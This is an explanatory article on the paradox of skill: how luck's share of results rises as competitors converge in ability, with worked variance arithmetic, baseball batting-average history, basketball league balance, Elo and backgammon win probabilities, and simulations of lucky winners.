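# The paradox of skill: how luck and noise narrow the differences between competitors

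## Skill, luck and relative ability

The paradox of skill is the finding that luck's share of results rises as competitors grow more alike in skill, even while their average skill improves. It can arise wherever skill and luck both affect results, as in baseball, poker, retailing and the stock market. Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, popularised it in *The Success Equation* (2012), his book on separating skill from luck. "It's not my idea," he said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, and he credited the Harvard biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had wondered why no baseball player since 1941 had batted .400 over a full season.

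In *Losing the Edge*, Gould found that the best and worst batting averages had both moved towards the league average as teams standardised their methods of play. He did not ask how much of a batter's season comes down to luck, a question Mauboussin took up.

Mauboussin sometimes shortens the result to "more skill means more luck", which is slightly wrong. He was more careful when he answered questions from the writer Samuel Arbesman. He said that skill tends to become more uniform as it increases, and that if luck's contribution stays stable, luck accounts for more of the outcome. Improvement alone doesn't increase luck's share, which would fall if a field's leaders improved faster than everyone else.

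### The additive model

The argument rests on a simple sum:

result = skill + luck

Skill here means the part of a competitor's results that would persist if the same people met again under the same conditions. Luck, or noise, is everything else that affects a result. Mauboussin illustrated this for Arbesman with a school maths test. A pupil's mark reflects how much of the material she knows, plus an error that depends on whether the teacher happened to ask about the parts she had studied. His essay *The Paradox of Skill*, which Russell Morreale (2014) reprinted for a city's financial commission in *An Informational Report of Active Investment Management*, describes two jars of numbered cards, one for skill and one for luck. A competitor's result is the sum of one card from each jar. The competitor keeps the skill card and draws a new luck card for every contest.

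Mauboussin also offers a quicker test, under which luck is whatever lies outside your control. By this test, a tennis player who trips over her own feet isn't unlucky, which is odd because the fall is very little help in predicting how she will play tomorrow. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, a paper on measuring luck in games, count such lapses as luck, along with dice rolls, because skill changes slowly while performance varies from game to game. The definition by persistence gives the same result.

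To say how much each part contributes, one needs a measure of spread. Variance is the standard choice. Take each competitor's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares; a field of near equals has a small variance and a mixed field a large one. Now write s for a competitor's distance from average skill and l for that day's luck, which averages zero. The squared distance of the result from the average is

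(s + l)² = s² + 2sl + l²

Averaged over many competitors and contests, s² gives the variance of skill and l² the variance of luck. If luck is independent of skill, so that strong players are no likelier than weak ones to have a good day, the positive and negative values of 2sl cancel out. That leaves

Var(result) = Var(skill) + Var(luck)

and the luck share is Var(luck) divided by Var(result).

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, reach the same quantity by considering prediction. It is the fraction of the variance in results that would remain unexplained for someone who knew every competitor's skill exactly. This fraction equals 1 − R², where R² is the usual measure of how much variation a prediction accounts for. So if the luck share is 20%, a perfect judge of skill could account for 80% of the variation in results.

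Suppose skill has a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 1. Results then have a variance of 5, and the luck share is 20%. If the weaker competitors catch up until the variance of skill is 1, and the variance of luck stays the same, results have a variance of 2 and the luck share rises to 50%. The calculation doesn't depend on average skill, which may have doubled or fallen in the meantime.

The change makes one result a weaker predictor of the next. In the original field, a competitor who finished 3 points above average should expect to finish about 2.4 points above it next time, because 80% of the spread was skill. After the convergence, the same competitor should expect to finish only 1.5 points above average. Statisticians call the multiplier, here 0.8 and then 0.5, a shrinkage factor. It ranges from 0, where the best guess for the next result is the average, to 1, where the best guess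 is the last result.

The luck share can also reach 50% without convergence, if the variance of skill stays at 4 while the variance of luck rises from 1 to 4, perhaps because matches become much shorter. The added noise spreads the results out (variance 8), whereas convergence bunched them together (variance 2). A ceiling on results can hide an advantage even without luck. If a maths test is so easy that every competent pupil gets full marks, the best pupil cannot show her lead. All three effects make a strong competitor look less remarkable, and a quick look at the league table is not enough to tell which is at work.

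The assumption that skill and luck are independent fails in some familiar cases. Online games often pair players with opponents of similar skill, which, as Gilbert and Wells point out, keeps everyone's win rate near 50%. Because stronger players face harder opponents, the term 2sl no longer averages zero, and someone judging by win rates alone would wrongly conclude that the game is all luck.

### Absolute and relative skill

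Absolute skill is how well someone performs against a fixed standard, such as a clock. Relative skill is how well they perform compared with the people they face. When A plays B, the higher result wins, so what matters is the difference between their results:

(skill of A − skill of B) + (luck of A − luck of B)

If two players each gain ten points of skill, the gap between them stays the same. Something similar has happened in baseball. Batters and pitchers are both far better than their predecessors, but because they improved at roughly the same rate, the contest between them is about as even as it was.

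A company can improve and still fall further behind a competitor. Mauboussin's essay gives an example from Phil Rosenzweig, a professor at the IMD business school. A large American retailer raised its inventory turnover, the number of times a year that it sells through its stock, by about a third, from 3.4 in 1994 to 4.6 in 2002. Its main competitor's turnover rose from 5.1 to 8.1 over the same years, so the gap between them doubled.

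Mauboussin exempts events such as the 100-metre dash, where in his view only absolute skill matters. That is true of a runner's time, but the medal goes to whoever runs faster than the others in the race. Absolute skill matters for its own sake where there is no opponent whose improvement can offset it. A patient, for example, benefits from a better surgeon even if every other surgeon has improved just as much.

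The subtraction above simplifies skill to a single number. Gilbert and Wells note that in some games A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, which no ranking on one scale can reproduce. In such games, being "more skilful" can depend on the opponent. A single number is still good enough for most purposes.

The share of luck in a game's results therefore also depends on who is playing. It rises when the players are nearly equal, even if the rules stay the same. A game can involve a lot of luck and still have depth. Poker rewards years of study, although the result of any one hand is close to arbitrary, while noughts and crosses has little room for either skill or luck. Marion Tinsley, the checkers champion whom Mauboussin uses as his example of almost pure skill, lost seven individual games in forty-five years, two of them to a computer program, Chinook. His near-perfect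 record was due as much to how far he surpassed his human opponents as to the nature of checkers.

### What people call luck

So far, luck has meant whatever skill leaves unexplained. That includes chance devices, opponents' unforeseeable choices, and causes that nobody has modelled. Greater skill affects these kinds of luck very differently.

Dice, shuffled cards and roulette wheels are obvious sources of luck, but their randomness depends mostly on what the players can measure. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) observe that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail, and counts as random only in models that leave that detail out. Radioactive decay differs because, in standard quantum mechanics, no extra information would make it predictable.

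In roulette, a little measurement can turn a losing game into a winning one. A European wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1, so a random bet loses 2.7% on average. Casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball is in motion, and on a level table the ball leaves the rim at the same speed on every spin. Someone who times the turns of the ball and wheel can therefore estimate when the ball will drop and which part of the wheel will be underneath. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, did this on a casino-grade wheel and put the expected return at 18% or better. An 18% return requires an average chance of only about 3.3% for each pocket backed, compared with 2.7% for a blind guess, so almost all of the uncertainty about the pocket remained. A casino can remove this advantage by closing the betting earlier.

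An opponent's choices are another source of unpredictability. Rock-paper-scissors has no dice, but a player who picks each option at random one time in three gives the other side nothing to exploit. Most people cannot choose that randomly. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020) reports an experiment in which 52 people each played 300 rounds against programs that predicted their next move from the preceding ones. A simple model with one fixed memory length beat most of the players, but the model that worked best varied greatly from person to person, so the researchers combined several models and switched between them during a match. The programs could win because choices that had seemed random were partly habitual. They would have gained no advantage, however good they were, against an opponent who chose each move by secretly rolling a die.

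An unlikely result can also have a cause that nobody has taken into account. In March 2005 the officials of Powerball, an American lottery, expected three or four tickets to win second prize in a draw and found 110, which cost the lottery $19 million more than planned. Their statisticians had allowed for six or seven times the expected number of winners, but this was nearly thirty times. Mauboussin recounts that a fortune-cookie factory had printed the same set of numbers on many slips. The winning numbers were drawn by chance, but the fortune cookies explain why so many people had picked them.

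Some of this ignorance comes from a lack of time or memory rather than a lack of facts. Gilbert and Wells borrow an example from the book *Characteristics of Games* in which one player names an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to give the digit of π at that position. A person can only guess, but a computer that had stored the first hundred million digits would always be right, so the game would involve no luck for the computer.

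Knowledge can also reduce this part of luck outside games, for example by making a hurricane's landfall a little more predictable for people in its path. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in early October 2026 conventional forecasts first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm proves little, but the meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros that no computer model he had seen performed better.

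It is harder to say how far the shrinking can go. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely links would spread on Twitter, using 852 million posts and many facts about the links and the people who posted them. Their best model accounted for 48% of the variance, up from about 34% in earlier work. The poster's past success alone predicted the spread nearly as well as all the facts together. The researchers interpret this plateau as a sign that much of the remaining variance is inherent in the way posts spread, though they concede that better data or methods might still reduce it. That concession seems right, because a plateau shows where one set of methods stopped improving, and the true limit may be higher.

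### A competitor who pulls away

The paradox of skill concerns competitors who become more alike. An AI far more capable than people would have the opposite effect, widening the differences in skill and reducing the luck share. Suppose nine competitors have a skill variance of 1 and luck also has a variance of 1, so the luck share is 50%. Adding a tenth competitor whose skill is 20 points above their average raises the variance of skill to about 37 and lowers the luck share to below 3%, though luck matters just as much as before among the original nine.

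The variance identity does not determine whether a real contest allows a lead of 20 points. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) proposes a relevant measure of luck, the chance of winning against an infinitely good opponent. That chance is zero in a game of pure skill and one half in a two-player game of pure luck. If it is well above zero, the weaker side will still win sometimes, however able the stronger side becomes. A much more capable AI's advantage would therefore depend on how large a lead each kind of contest allows, and on how much of what people now attribute to luck would still be luck for a player who knew more.

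## Why luck matters more when competitors become alike

Competitors may become more alike in skill because teams choose their players from a larger population, because everyone learns the same methods, or because the best players are so close to the limit of human ability that the others catch up. Baseball's unusually long records make it possible to check whether this happens, and the disappearance of the .400 hitter is the standard example.

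### What makes skill converge

Suppose a league always fills its 500 places with the ablest people available, and ability follows a bell curve. Distance along the curve is measured in standard deviations, and a standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the league draws on a million people, its best player will typically be about 4.8 standard deviations above the population's average, and its 500th player about 3.3. If it draws on ten million, those figures rise to 5.3 and 3.9. The whole league is better, but the gap between first and last has shrunk only from about 1.5 standard deviations to 1.4.

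That is a small change for a tenfold increase in population, and its direction depends on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve, whose tail thins out faster and faster. If ability had a heavier tail, as incomes do, a larger population would contain such extreme individuals that the distance would grow.

The evidence from real leagues is similarly mixed. Schmidt and Berri (2005) found in *Concentration of Playing Talent* that the growing geographic diversity of baseball players had reduced the variability of individual performance. But Schmidt (2021) pointed out in *The Competitive Returns to the Global Search for Talent* that newcomers can also widen the gaps if they are exceptionally productive or mostly join teams that are already strong. He found that competition did become closer as the share of foreign-born players rose, though the effect has weakened over time.

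Shared methods probably matter more. Gould gave the example of Willie Keeler, who in the 1890s could aim the ball at gaps in the field because fielders hadn't yet learnt where to stand. Once every team positioned its fielders well, the gaps closed. Good technique also spreads from stronger competitors to weaker ones, who have more to gain from it.

The last cause is what Gould later called the "wall" of human performance. Andres summarises Gould's argument in *Can Stephen Jay Gould’s theory explain why there were no batting Triple* as saying that better training and wider recruitment push players towards a limit none can pass. The players nearest the limit have the least room to improve, so the rest close in on them.

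None of this need affect luck. A batting average is a player's hits divided by his at-bats (his turns at the plate, leaving out walks and a few other cases). Fans write it to three decimals, so .400 means four hits in every ten at-bats, and they call a thousandth a "point". If a batter's true chance of a hit is p and he has n at-bats, chance alone gives his average a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

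For a .260 hitter with 500 at-bats, this comes to about .020, or 20 points, so he will finish above .280 about one season in six without improving. The result depends only on p and n. Pitchers have improved along with batters, so p has stayed roughly the same, and n has changed little since the early 1900s.

### The last .400 season

Major league batters reached .400 thirteen times between 1901 and 1941, when Ted Williams batted .406. Nobody has done it since. The simplest explanations are that batters got worse or pitchers got better, and either change should lower the average for the whole league.

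Gould compared two decades in which the American League's overall batting average was nearly the same, .259 from 1911 to 1920 and .257 from 1951 to 1960. In the earlier decade, someone batted .400 in three of the ten seasons. In the later one, only three league leaders beat .348, an average that had been good enough for fifth place in 1912.

He then compared the league average for each year with the five highest and five lowest averages among regular players. In the nineteenth century the top five stood 91 points above the league average. The gap fell to 81 points for 1901–1930 and 69 for the next five decades. The bottom five also moved closer to the average, from 71 points below it in the earliest decade to the mid-40s early in the twentieth century and the mid-30s later on. The narrowing at the bottom is the better evidence, because better pitching alone might have brought the best batters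 down but would hardly have brought the worst ones closer to the average.

Gould acknowledged that some of the early spread was luck, because teams in the 1870s played only 65 to 85 games a season. He also acknowledged that the gap at the bottom widened again in the 1970s, after the leagues added teams and gave regular places to weaker players. He had expected the expansion to disturb the pattern more than it did.

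The standard deviation summarises the whole field rather than its extremes. Albert (2026) calculated it for every season from 1901 to 2019 in *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates*, counting players with at least 300 at-bats. It fell from .037 in the 1900s to .030 in the 1940s and was .029 in the 2010s. Gould found that league averages had hovered around .260. If we take that as the mean, a .400 season was 3.8 standard deviations above it in the 1900s, 4.7 in the 1940s and 4.8 in the 2010s.

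On these figures, nearly all the narrowing had happened by the time Williams batted .406, and his season was almost as extraordinary then as it would be now. A Japanese blog quotes Mauboussin as reporting a larger fall after 1941, from .0326 in the 1940s to .0274 in the 2000s (成功を得るためのビン's *能力のパラドックス(2)(マイケル・モーブッシン)* (2013)). He calculated that Williams's .406 was equivalent to .380 in 2011. The two calculations presumably use different cut-offs for who counts as a regular player.

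*The .400 Club* (McCotter, 2004) compares how rare a .400 batting average was in 1894 and 2004. In 1894 it was 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, which about one regular batter in 31 could expect to reach. In 2004 it was 4.21 standard deviations above, and the odds were one in 79,000. With roughly 250 regulars a year, that means one .400 season in about three centuries.

But 1894 was an exceptionally good year for batters. McCotter's figures imply that regular players averaged about .318, roughly fifty points more than in 2004. If the average had fallen that far but the spread had stayed the same, .400 would have been about 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the narrowing spread accounts for only about half of the change. High league averages also helped batters reach .400 in the 1920s, since eight of the thirteen .400 seasons fell between 1920 and 1930. The odds are rough because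 they assume that batting averages follow a bell curve exactly, and small departures from that curve greatly change the odds four standard deviations from the mean.

### Splitting the batting average in two

Gould treated the batting average as a measure of one ability. Albert split it into two. To get a hit, a batter must first avoid striking out, and then the ball he has struck must turn into a hit rather than an out. Write c for the share of at-bats that don't end in a strikeout, and f for the share of those that become hits, which Albert calls the finishing rate. Then

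batting average = c × f

exactly, for every player. In 2025 Aaron Judge batted .331 with a c of .704 and an f of .470. Jacob Wilson batted .311, not much lower, with a c of .920 and an f of .338. Avoiding strikeouts is much the steadier of the two abilities. Its correlation from one season to the next is typically 0.86 (1 would mean that players kept exactly the same relative positions), compared with 0.44 for finishing.

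Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that the variances can be added up:

Var(log average) = Var(log c) + Var(log f) + 2 Cov(log c, log f)

The last term, the covariance, is negative and reduces the total if players who are good at one thing tend to be bad at the other. To estimate the spread of skill, Albert also subtracted the variance that chance alone would produce. The luck share can be calculated from his estimates for three decades, shown in the table.

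| | 1900s | 1940s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at avoiding strikeouts | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 0.0071 |
| Skill at finishing | 0.0109 | 0.0050 | 0.0054 |
| Covariance term | +0.0007 | −0.0010 | −0.0066 |
| **Total variance of skill** | 0.0131 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| **Variance of luck** | 0.0064 | 0.0060 | 0.0063 |
| **Luck share** | 33% | 50% | 52% |

The lower three rows fit the paradox of skill almost exactly. Over a century, the variance of luck barely changed while the variance of skill fell by more than half, so the luck share rose from a third to a half.

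The upper rows fit Gould's argument less well. Between the 1900s and the 2010s, the variance of finishing skill halved, as he would have predicted. But the variance of skill at avoiding strikeouts grew about 4.6-fold, so batters became much less alike in this respect. The correlation between the two skills went from almost none (0.09) to −0.53, which means that modern players who seldom strike out tend to be poor finishers.

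Albert calls Gould's account incomplete for this reason. When he combines the modern variances with the covariance of the 1900s, the total variance of skill is 0.0132, slightly above its starting value. He concludes that batting averages have bunched together because of the trade-off between the two skills, rather than a general convergence. A .400 hitter has to excel at both, and players who do have become rare.

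In a second paper, *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play*, Albert (2026) traced the trade-off to home runs. In the 1900s, about one in 200 at-bats that didn't end in a strikeout produced a home run, and home-run hitters struck out about as often as other batters. By the 2010s, the home-run rate on those at-bats was nine times higher, and the correlation between avoiding strikeouts and hitting home runs had reached −0.58. Removing this correlation from the modern figures restores 72% of the lost variance. Season totals can't show why the correlation developed, but Albert suggests changes in pitching, batters' approach, and how teams weigh strikeouts against power as possible causes.

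Albert is right that Gould's account is incomplete, but his comparison of the first decade with the last understates how much it explains. The middle column of the table shows that the variance of skill had already fallen to its modern level by the 1940s, when the trade-off was still weak. About four-fifths of that fall came from finishing, where batters had become more alike. After the 1940s, finishing skill hardly converged. Differences in strikeouts grew enormously, but the trade-off cancelled them out. Gould's explanation therefore accounts well for the disappearance of .400 hitting, but much less well for its absence in the eight decades since.

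The trade-off between hitting for power and avoiding strikeouts may also help explain a puzzle that Andres left open. A batter wins the Triple Crown by leading his league in batting average, home runs and runs batted in. Nine did so in the 34 seasons before 1967, but only one had done so since that year when Andres wrote. Andres thought that convergence had made it harder to lead in three categories at once. But the number of pitchers who won their own Triple Crown rose from seven to ten over the same periods. Convergence should have affected both pitchers and batters, while a worsening trade-off would affect only batters.

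### How good was the competition?

Measuring how far a player stood above his contemporaries doesn't account for how good those contemporaries were. A batter 4 standard deviations above the average of a weak field may be a worse player than one 3.5 above the average of a strong field. In *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling*, Yan, Burgos and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this by using the size of the population the players came from. They named the method after Gould's book *Full House*.

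The method first ranks each player against the others in the same season, with extra credit for a leader who is far ahead of the runner-up. It then assumes that the league's players were the most talented of everyone who might have played. The best regular in a league drawn from ten million people therefore gets a higher talent score than the best regular in a league drawn from one million. Finally, the researchers convert the scores back into ordinary statistics, as if everyone had played in the National League of 1977 to 1989.

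Nobody counted potential baseball players, so Yan and colleagues estimated their number. They took the number of men aged 20 to 29 in the American Northeast and Midwest, where the game began, and divided it by the share of major league players who came from there. For example, if two million such men supplied half of the players, the estimated pool would be four million. They then adjusted for wars, the exclusion and gradual admission of Black players, and changes in the public's interest in baseball.

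The results favour recent players. Tony Gwynn's 1997 season gets a higher talent score than Ty Cobb's 1911 season, although Cobb batted .420 and Gwynn's average was lower. Gwynn also has the highest adjusted career average, .342, compared with Cobb's .320. Babe Ruth stood further above his contemporaries in his best home-run seasons than Barry Bonds did in his, but Bonds scores higher because he came from a much larger pool. Even after adjustment, no player stays near .400 for long, and the best four-year average is José Altuve's .367.

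The number of places on teams matters as well as the size of the talent pool. Yan and colleagues estimate that a modestly good player of 2023 would have been worth barely more to a team in the 1950s, although the pool was far smaller then. The major leagues had 16 teams in the 1950s and 30 in 2023, so the earlier teams could be choosier. Gould expected the same effect from expansion.

Full House Modeling supports the idea that average skill has risen, but partly by assumption. Yan and colleagues assume that talent has the same distribution in every generation and that the most talented people reach the major leagues, so a larger pool must produce better players. The model also can't show that skill has converged, because they assume a heavy-tailed distribution of talent, under which a larger pool would spread the best players further apart. They found that the choice of distribution doesn't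 affect their rankings, since it leaves the order of the players unchanged, but any claim about the gaps between players would depend on it.

### Basketball and the shortage of tall people

The economist David Berri has used Gould's argument to explain why the gaps between competitors stayed wide in basketball. The Sports Economist's *The Short Supply of Tall People is Getting Longer* quotes a passage in which he argues that leagues become more competitive as their talent pool expands, but that basketball is held back because most enthusiasts aren't tall enough. The average player in the National Basketball Association (NBA) is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, according to Macmillan Learning's *For Most Teams, The NBA Season Is Already Over. But That's OK!*. Very few people are that tall, and fewer still are also great athletes. A handful of teams get them, and the others sign considerably less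 able players.

The NBA is less balanced than the other big American leagues. Economists compare leagues by the Noll–Scully ratio, which divides the standard deviation of teams' winning percentages by the standard deviation that luck alone would produce if all the teams were equal. A perfectly balanced league scores about 1. Davis, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *Market Size Disparity Moderates Competitive Balance Interventions in US Sports Leagues*, calculated averages for 1967 to 2023 of 2.72 in basketball, 1.98 in ice hockey, 1.81 in baseball and 1.55 in American football. Basketball's ratio has stayed high despite a salary cap, a minimum payroll, a tax on big spenders and revenue sharing. Differences in market size don't obviously explain the imbalance either, since the football league has the most unequal home markets and the closest competition.

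However, basketball could have the highest ratio because its games are less noisy, even if its teams were no further apart in ability. Each side has the ball around a hundred times in an NBA game, which gives a slightly better team many chances to gain points on its opponent. Football and baseball teams get fewer chances to score. Berri's explanation is plausible, but comparing leagues in this way can't show whether basketball players differ more in skill or basketball games are less noisy.

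Mauboussin also accepts basketball as an exception. According to the investment research firm Valuentum, which doubts that the paradox is a general rule, he says the variance of results in professional basketball grew as skill improved, and he too points to the wide variation among tall players. Valuentum adds that results can also bunch together because everyone is bad. Children who are too weak to hit a home run all finish the season with none, so similar results don't prove high skill.

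### When the paradox holds

The exact condition follows from the definition of the luck share, which can be rewritten as

luck share = 1 / (1 + Var(skill)/Var(luck))

Luck's share of the variation in results rises only when the variance of skill falls relative to the variance of luck. If everyone's skill improves by the same amount, that share stays the same. But if everyone improves by 10%, the gaps between them also grow by 10%, which raises the variance of skill by 21% and lowers luck's share.

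Luck's share of the variance in results can fall even as competitors become more alike, if the variance of luck shrinks proportionally faster than the variance of skill. If the variance of skill falls from 4 to 2 while the variance of luck falls from 1 to 0.4, luck's share drops from 20% to about 17%. Lengthening a contest can have this effect, because doubling the number of at-bats halves the variance in batting averages due to chance.

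Improvement can reduce the effect of luck when people compete against a fixed task. By the p(1 − p) in the earlier formula, someone who hits a target half the time has a variance of 0.25 per shot, while someone who hits it 95% of the time has a variance of less than 0.05. As all the competitors approach a perfect score, both skill and luck spread the results less, and luck's share of the variation could rise or fall. This complication doesn't arise in baseball because the pitchers have improved too.

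How much luck matters also depends on which result is measured. Batters have become more alike in batting average but far less alike in how often they strike out, so luck now explains more of the differences in batting average and probably less of the differences in strikeouts.

Even where differences in skill have narrowed, they may widen again. *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, published by the Society for American Baseball Research, estimates how much skill and luck contributed to the variation in teams' win totals in each decade. The standard deviation due to luck has stayed between 6.1 and 6.4 wins since 1901, which is what tossing a coin for every game would give. The standard deviation due to skill fell from 15.3 wins in 1901–1910 to 7.8 in the 1980s, then rose to 9.9 in the first decade of this century. Over the same periods, luck's share of the variance in wins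 rose from 14% to 39%, then fell to 29%.

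## How a skill gap becomes a chance of winning

The luck share describes a whole field, such as a baseball league. To work out how often one competitor will beat another, we need to know the skill gap between them and how much each one's performance varies from contest to contest.

### A single contest

Suppose A is better than B by a skill gap of Δ. In every contest, each player's result varies around his or her skill along a bell curve (the normal distribution) with standard deviation σ, and A's luck has no connection with B's. A's winning margin is then

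Δ + (luck of A − luck of B)

The variances of the two players' luck add up, although the formula subtracts one from the other, because a bad day for B helps A as much as a good day for A does. The margin therefore has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. A loses only if the difference in luck goes against her by more than Δ, so her chance of winning is

P = Φ(Δ/(σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

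With σ = 1, a gap of 0.2 gives A a 56% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives her 76%, and a gap of 3 gives her 98%. If B narrows the gap from 1 to 0.2, A goes from winning about three contests in four to slightly more than half, even if both have improved greatly. More noise also lowers A's chance. If the gap stays at 3 but σ rises from 1 to 5, it drops from 98% to 66%. Only the ratio of the gap to the noise matters, so you can't tell from A's record of wins and losses whether B has narrowed the gap or the game has become more random.

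### Adding up rounds

A noisy contest favours the better player much more strongly if it has many rounds and the highest total wins. Over n rounds, A's expected lead grows to nΔ. The variance of each player's luck also grows n times, so its standard deviation grows only √n times. The chance of winning on the total is therefore

P = Φ(√n × Δ/(σ√2))

In the noisy game, with Δ = 3 and σ = 5, A's expected lead over 25 rounds is 75. The noise in each player's total has a standard deviation of 25, so A's chance of winning is back to 98%.

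| Skill gap | Noise (σ) | One round | Total of 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 56% | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 99.98% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 5 | 66% | 98% |

Counting rounds won works slightly less well than adding up scores, because it ignores the margins. In the noisy game, A would win a majority of 25 rounds about 96% of the time.

The better player needs about 9(σ/Δ)² rounds to have a 98% chance of winning, where Δ is the skill gap. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same chance. When σ = 1, a gap of 0.2 takes about 225 rounds. As competitors' skills converge, a format that used to identify the best one can soon become too short.

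A skill gap can be slow to show in forecasting contests. They often use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores 0.25 on every question. Someone who always says 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. Her error raises her average score by 0.01, while luck moves her score on each question up or down by 0.1.

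Over 100 questions, she expects to lose by a total of 1, and the noise in her total is √100 × 0.1, which is also 1, so she will beat the perfect forecaster about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, the expected loss is twice the noise, and her chance falls to about 2%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the same two percentages for a forecaster who is off by 10%. If she were off by only 5 points, her chance would not fall to 16% until 400 questions.

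### Abelson's paradox

The psychologist Robert Abelson pointed out in 1985 that batting skill explains only about 0.3% of the variance in the outcome of a single at-bat. This seems surprisingly low for an ability that teams value so highly, and the puzzle is now called Abelson's paradox.

The figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose batters' true averages have a mean of .270 and a standard deviation of .025, which makes the variance of skill 0.000625. A single at-bat is either a hit or not, so its variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.197. Dividing the variance of skill by this number gives 0.3%. Averaging over 500 at-bats makes the variance due to chance 500 times smaller but leaves the variance of skill unchanged, so skill accounts for about 61% of the variance in season averages. Skill and luck contribute equally at about 315 at-bats.

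The same is true of two individual batters. In one at-bat each, a .300 hitter does better than a .250 hitter 22.5% of the time, does worse 17.5% of the time, and ties otherwise. Over 500 at-bats each, the .300 hitter gets more hits about 96% of the time. The 0.3% figure is correct, but it applies to a single at-bat, and a team has thousands of them in a season.

### Elo ratings and match length

The formula for P requires a measure of skill, which nobody can observe directly. Chess organisations estimate it from past results with Elo ratings. After each game the winner gains points and the loser drops some, with larger changes after a surprising result. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

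expected score of A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 300-point lead gives an expected score of 85%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, the same as a skill gap of one σ in the earlier formula, so one can think of 200 Elo points as roughly one standard deviation of a player's performance.

This S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, is almost the same as the one based on Φ when players are close in rating, but the two differ for large mismatches. At a gap of 600 points, the underdog's expected score is about 3.1% on the logistic curve and 1.7% on the Φ curve. At 1,000 points the figures are 0.3% and 0.02%, a fifteenfold difference. Players that far apart seldom meet, so there are few results to check the curves against, and a prediction about such a match depends heavily on which curve the forecaster assumes.

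Elo ratings also combine skill with the noise of the game. A 300-point lead means an expected score of 85% in chess or in a game with dice. But a player needs a much larger advantage in ability to earn that lead in the game with dice, because the better player loses some games to bad rolls.

The First Internet Backgammon Server (FIBS) deals with the dice by including the length of the match. Backgammon players usually agree to play until one of them reaches a set number of points, n. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D, the server's formula gives her chance of winning as

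P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D√n/2000))

In backgammon, a 300-point rating gap gives the stronger player a 59% chance of winning a one-point match and an 85% chance of winning a 25-point match. The same gap also gives 85% in chess, because the backgammon formula multiplies the gap by √25/2000 for a 25-point match, which equals the 1/400 used in chess. A backgammon programme's winning percentage therefore means little unless the length of the matches is known.

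The √n is only an approximation for backgammon, because a 25-point match doesn't contain 25 equal rounds. Some games are worth several points, and players can double the stakes during a game. The approximation fits well enough to be useful, but it doesn't follow from the argument about adding up independent rounds.

In all these formulas, the favourite's chance approaches 100% as the skill gap grows, but in some games it may not. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* adds a limit by supposing that a coin toss decides a fraction α of games, while skill decides the others in the usual way. If α is 20%, a player who would win 85% of the time on skill alone wins 78%, and an infinitely good player wins 90%, which is the skill ceiling. A longer match can still raise the favourite's chance if each game has its own coin toss. Someone who wins 90% of single games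 wins a best-of-five match 99% of the time.

### Why winners of large contests are usually lucky

In a large field, the best competitor has to finish ahead of everyone else. The economist Robert Frank simulated contests by giving each contestant random scores for skill and luck, then weighting the result 98% towards skill and 2% towards luck. According to Financial Advisor's *Why luck plays a big role in making you rich*, the most skilled of 1,000 contestants won only 22% of the time, and the most skilled of 100,000 won 6% of the time.

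If skill and luck scores are equally spread out, luck's share of the variance in results across the whole field is 0.02²/(0.98² + 0.02²), or about 0.04%, far less than its 2% weight suggests. But only contestants within two points of the highest weighted skill score can win, because luck adds at most two points when scores are out of 100. A larger field puts more people in that range, where they differ so little in skill that luck separates them.

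Matt Mazewski, who reviewed Frank's book *Success and Luck* for Commonweal in 2016, attributes the result to how rarely two unlikely events coincide. The most talented person in a big field is usually barely ahead of the next few, and is very unlikely to be the luckiest as well. Someone almost as good but luckier will often win. A mediocre contestant still has little chance, because in Frank's simulation nobody can make up more than two points through luck.

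Selecting a group rather than a single winner has a similar effect. Significance, a statistics magazine, describes a simulation in which 450 of 100,000 PhD students become professors, with luck weighted at 5%. The professors average 92 out of 100 for merit, compared with 75 for all the students, and 69 for luck, where the average for all the students would be about 50.

Competitors need luck repeatedly to win a contest with several stages. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) simulated large tournaments and called a competitor "very lucky" in a round if her luck was in the top quarter of the possible range. Most late-round winners had been very lucky in more than half of their rounds. They were also highly talented, but some opponents they knocked out near the end were at least as talented.

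The weight of luck in these simulations is an assumption, so they can't show how much luck matters in real careers. They do show that the winner of a contest can be lucky even when luck plays only a tiny part in it.

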